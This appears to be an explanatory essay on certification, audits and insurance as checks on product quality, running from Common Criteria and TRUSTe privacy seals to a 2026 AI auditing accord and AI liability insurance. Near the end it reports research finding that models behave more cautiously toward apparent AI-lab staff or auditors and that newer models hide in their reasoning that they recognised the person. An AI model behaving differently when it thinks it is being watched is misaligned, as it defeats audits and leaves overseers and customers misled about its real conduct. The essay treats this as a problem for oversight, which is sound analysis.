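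Letting vendors shop around for a laboratory makes it easier to get a flawed product certified, even if every laboratory is honest. Suppose each laboratory has a 20% chance of overlooking a serious flaw. A vendor that must accept the first verdict has a 20% chance of getting a flawed product certified. If it can try five laboratories and needs only one pass, that chance rises to 67%, assuming the laboratories make their mistakes independently. In practice, a vendor would probably ask around and go straight to the most lenient laboratory.

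The schemes' designers licensed the laboratories so that any that cut corners could lose its licence. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. The laboratories had mostly given vendors what they wanted, to users' detriment, and he thinks the lack of real sanctions probably contributed. Disputes are a biased sample, because evaluations that go well are unlikely to be disputed. Still, Moore and Anderson wrote a decade later that the Common Criteria had been "repeatedly gamed".

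A certificate can leave buyers worse off. If someone forges your digital signature, you will want a court to order the release of the signing product's technical records. Anderson warns that a court may be much less willing to do so if the product is certified. British banks hoped their security modules would give them similar protection when customers disputed withdrawals, and a consulting firm with certified procedures might seek the same protection when a client complains about invented references.

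### Why websites with privacy seals were less trustworthy

In the 2000s, websites could pay organisations such as TRUSTe and BBBOnLine for a seal to reassure visitors about privacy. Visitors couldn't easily tell whether a site deserved its seal, but automated tests by a company called SiteAdvisor could help. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on a virtual computer to look for spyware. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) compared the test results with TRUSTe's and BBBOnLine's member lists for about half a million popular sites.

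| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. One sealholder made advertising software disguised as a printer driver to avoid removal. An email address given to another received 485 messages a week. Certified sites tend to be more complex, which gives them more ways to fail a test, but the difference remained statistically significant when Edelman compared only sites with forms or downloads.

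A seal is informative only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones. In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. He attributes this to adverse selection, meaning that the sites with the most to hide were the most eager to get certified.

TRUSTe, which certified websites, did little to keep out untrustworthy sites. It charged sites up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on their own assessments of their practices. It revoked only two certificates in ten years. None of the 3,416 complaints it received from January 2003 led it to demand a change, revoke a certificate or visit a site. It earned a fee only if it approved a site. It also told users in its terms not to rely on its certificates, which protected it when it was wrong.

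TRUSTe (2006) disputed an early version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful one had to change something first. But a certifier can reject many bad applicants and still certify too many others. Suppose 1,050 sites apply, 176 of them untrustworthy, and the certifier rejects 126 of those 176 and certifies all the other applicants. It has rejected 12% of applicants and 72% of the untrustworthy ones, yet 5.4% of the sites it certifies are untrustworthy, the same share as in Edelman's data.

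A better objection is that SiteAdvisor's tests didn't measure what TRUSTe certified. A site could send its users hundreds of emails a week without breaking TRUSTe's rules. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, replies that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good conduct. So the study is better evidence that the seal misled visitors than that TRUSTe misapplied its rules.

The seal also became less reliable over time. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 failed the later tests, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 on its full list in January 2006. Edelman suggests that visitors were slow to learn, so dubious sites could profit from a reputation that the early members had earned.

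BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely than TRUSTe did, and its members did better, but the difference rests on three bad sites and isn't statistically significant. Edelman writes that the advantage also holds among complex sites, but his table shows the opposite, again without statistical significance. The closer examination was slow, and BBBOnLine had a backlog of applications. It issued only 631 privacy seals and then closed the program to new applicants, while TRUSTe continued. If buyers can't tell a strict certifier from a lax one, certifiers can have a lemons problem of their own.

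### Six AI companies hire their own auditors

On 29 September 2026 the heads or senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an "independent external auditor" to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to review the findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

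The auditors may therefore start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. They could help write the standards, but they would then be judging their own work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her company sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules about who can do them, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, argues that the companies can still decide the scope of their own oversight.

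As under the Common Criteria, the company being examined hires the examiner. Because the accord is voluntary, any penalty for a careless auditor would have to come from its contract, the courts or its reputation. Suppose an auditor finds a serious flaw and would lose a client worth $5 million in future profit by reporting it. If there is a 5% chance that the flaw later comes to light and someone blames the auditor, keeping quiet is more profitable unless the blame would cost the auditor at least $100 million. Few audit firms outside the largest accounting networks could survive a loss that large.

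Auditors also disagree about how to do the work. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. At Anthropic, they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable.

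Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, objects that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them. He also says auditors need to talk to people, because a million documents are as useless as none. These two points partly conflict, because an auditor who spends months talking to staff will probably get to know them well. Rotating auditors between companies might help, though each new team would have to learn the systems from scratch.

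AI models can also behave differently for different people. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI labs. If a model recognises an auditor, the auditor might therefore see better behaviour than an ordinary customer would.

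The accord covers only developers' safety controls. The Australian government could not have learned from an audit of OpenAI's controls whether anyone at Deloitte had looked up the references. An auditor would have to examine Deloitte's procedures or a sample of its reports to find that out.

One new scheme comes closer to assessing the deployer. According to Desai, the American accountants' association AICPA and a start-up called AIUC have combined two assessments. In the first, SOC 2, an accountant examines how a company protects its customers' data. The second, AIUC-1, tests the company's AI agents every quarter, which matters because developers often replace their models. But a good score applies to the agent in general, so a client still has to find out whether anyone checked the particular report it bought.

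### How a premium could reward checking

Anderson mentions an older arrangement in which laboratories test equipment for the insurance companies that own or fund them. The insurers pay if the equipment fails, so they have the same reason to be strict as the government had under the Orange Book. AIUC also sells insurance, so its certificates may eventually work similarly, if whoever sets the tests also bears some of the losses.

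Insurers can reward checking with lower premiums. In the earlier example, 2% of outputs are wrong, each error costs $5,000 and a $20 check catches 90% of errors. If the deployer owes the whole loss, the insurer expects to pay $100 per unchecked output and $10 per checked one. An insurer that can see which outputs the deployer checks can take $90 off the premium for each output it checks, and the deployer will spend $20 to get that discount.

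Even without insurance, a deployer has a reason to check AI output, because it would pay for the errors itself. But an insurer with many clients may know the error rate much better than any one of them. A lawyer who believes that an AI tool almost never invents a case may ignore warnings about it, but will probably notice a large premium discount for reading the cited cases.

If the insurer can't see whether deployers check, it has to charge them all the same premium, and each deployer saves $20 by skipping the check. The usual remedy is a deductible, the part of each loss that the insured firm pays itself. A check lowers the chance of an error by 1.8 percentage points, so it saves the deployer at least $20 on average if the deductible is $1,111 or more. That is about 22% of the $5,000 loss, the same break-even share as for a deployer with no insurance.

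Insurance can't compensate for weak liability. If the law makes the deployer pay only a tenth of each loss, a check that prevents $90 in losses saves the insurer only $9, so the insurer has no reason to give a $20 discount for it. Premiums pass on the incentive that liability creates, perhaps more accurately than the deployer would judge it alone, but they don't reflect the losses of people who have no legal claim.

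### What cyber insurance did for security

Moore and Anderson describe models by Jens Grossklags and colleagues in which firms can either protect themselves, which also makes other firms safer, or reduce their own losses after an attack, for instance by keeping backups. When reducing losses is cheaper than protection, attackers strike with full force and firms absorb the damage. Backups are often the best choice for society too, but they do nothing for other people whom a compromised machine harms. An insurance payment for the firm's own losses has the same limitation.

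Evidence from the first two decades of cyber insurance was mostly disappointing. Romanosky and three colleagues examined more than 100 American policies in a 2019 study and found that many insurers used very simple formulas, such as a flat rate or a rate based on the firm's revenue. Some took their rates from competitors or from other kinds of insurance. Only the more sophisticated insurers adjusted the price for particular security measures, and a firm charged a flat rate can't lower its premium by patching faster.

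The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped. Insurers were competing for customers in a profitable market, and an insurer that asked too many questions could lose the sale to a rival that asked fewer. Laboratories under the Common Criteria had much the same problem because vendors could choose among them, but a lenient insurer, unlike a lenient laboratory, eventually has to pay claims.

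Ransomware then brought those claims. American cyber insurance prices were 130% higher at the end of 2021 than a year earlier, according to the insurance broker Marsh. Many insurers began refusing to cover firms that didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. This is reasonable evidence that insurers can push firms to take a specific precaution once losses are large and the precaution is easy to name. It doesn't show how much safer the firms became, because attackers and defences changed at the same time.

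Even a simple precaution can be hard to verify. An Illinois electronics company, International Control Services, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication for administrative access. After a ransomware attack in 2022, Travelers alleged that the company had used it only on its firewall and went to court to cancel the policy. The company agreed to the cancellation. The threat of losing coverage gives firms a reason to answer honestly, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the loss. It would be even harder for an insurer to establish whether a lawyer reads the cases cited in a brief.

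### Why AI errors are hard to insure

Moore and Anderson complained that firms hid their losses from cyberattacks, which made the risk hard to manage. Cyber insurers now have tens of thousands of claims to learn from. AI insurers have far fewer, and a model may have been replaced twice before claims from its errors reach court. Many errors also never come to light, so insurers can't conclude from a low number of claims that the work was good.

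A larger difficulty is that many clients may make claims at once. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million. The expected loss is $10 million a year, or $10,000 per client. If the losses are independent, they will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. Now suppose all the clients use the same AI model, which has a 1% chance a year of causing them all to lose $1 million at once. The expected loss is unchanged, but the insurer must keep $1 billion available to cover it. If that costs 5% a year, it adds $50,000 to each client's premium, five times the expected loss per client.

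Real failures lie between these extremes. Spreading clients across several developers helps less than it seems to, because models from different companies share many errors. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which hit firms worldwide at once, is a precedent for this kind of shared failure. Parametrix, which insures against cloud outages, estimated that the update cost Fortune 500 companies $5.4 billion and that insurance would cover only 10% to 20% of this.

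### Exclusions, new policies and guarantees

Many ordinary business insurance policies don't mention AI, so they may cover its errors by default. Some insurers have started to address AI explicitly. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. That insurance mainly covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation, so a firm whose policy has the exclusion might have no cover if its chatbot defamed someone.

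W. R. Berkley's exclusion goes further because it is for professional and directors' liability policies and excludes almost any use of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion yet. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could afford a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not 10,000 losses at once from one developer's mistake.

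An insurance exclusion can lead a large consulting firm to check its work more, because the firm now bears losses that its insurer used to cover. But a small firm that couldn't pay a big claim has little more to lose than before, and its client may recover nothing.

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that covers losses when an AI system performs much worse than expected. Armilla tests the system first, and the policy might pay if, for example, a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% in the test to 85% later. This rewards the client for noticing when a system gets worse, but the client or its customers still bear any losses from the original 5% of errors. Munich Re has offered a related product since 2018 that backs an AI supplier's promise to customers that its system will reach a stated level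 of performance.

Insurers generally quote a price for each client, so there are few published premiums to compare. Coverage limits can also be small compared with the possible losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, though one person told the newspaper the figure was much lower. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case brought by authors. A developer facing a claim of that size will bear most of it itself, however its insurer judges its precautions.

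Some AI suppliers sell outcomes instead of access to a system. The software company Intercom introduced a price of 99 cents for each customer question that its AI agent resolves, and charges nothing if the agent fails. This works like a guarantee that covers at most the fee. If a wrong answer about a refund costs a shopper $50, Intercom bears about 2% of the loss. It may bear none, because it also counts a question as resolved when the customer leaves without asking for more help, as a shopper who believes a wrong answer would.

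Under a stronger guarantee, the supplier would pay for the harm its system caused. It would then have to determine which losses the system had caused and charge enough to cover customers who use the answers carelessly. Both problems are familiar from insurance, and they may explain why suppliers prefer to offer refunds.

### When a third party's word is worth something

An auditor, certifier or insurer has a reason to be careful if approving bad work costs it more, on average, than the approval earns. Edelman suggests making certifiers liable when they are negligent, though he notes that similar legal claims against credit rating agencies and auditors have had mixed results. Liability can also come too late. If an error takes fifteen years to surface, the certifier may have closed, and the people who approved the work will probably have left.

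Court filings come closest to meeting these conditions. Errors in them are found quickly and the client may have a malpractice claim, so a lawyer's insurer could soon learn which firms check their work. Policy reports and the screening of job applicants are the worst cases, because their errors are rarely found. An insurer could sell cheap cover for that work without inspecting it, because it would rarely have to pay a claim.

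Buyers or regulators could expose some hidden errors by planting test cases whose right answers they already know. Suppose a buyer adds 20 known errors to work that a certifier will examine, and accepts the certifier only if it finds at least 16. A certifier that catches 90% of errors would pass about 96% of the time, while one that catches half would pass less than 1%. Similarly, a regulator could test a hiring system by sending it made-up applications from obviously qualified people.

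These tests work only for errors that somebody has thought of, and only if the certifier or AI system being tested can't tell. The Transluce results suggest that the second condition may be hard to meet with the newest models. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but newer ones don't.
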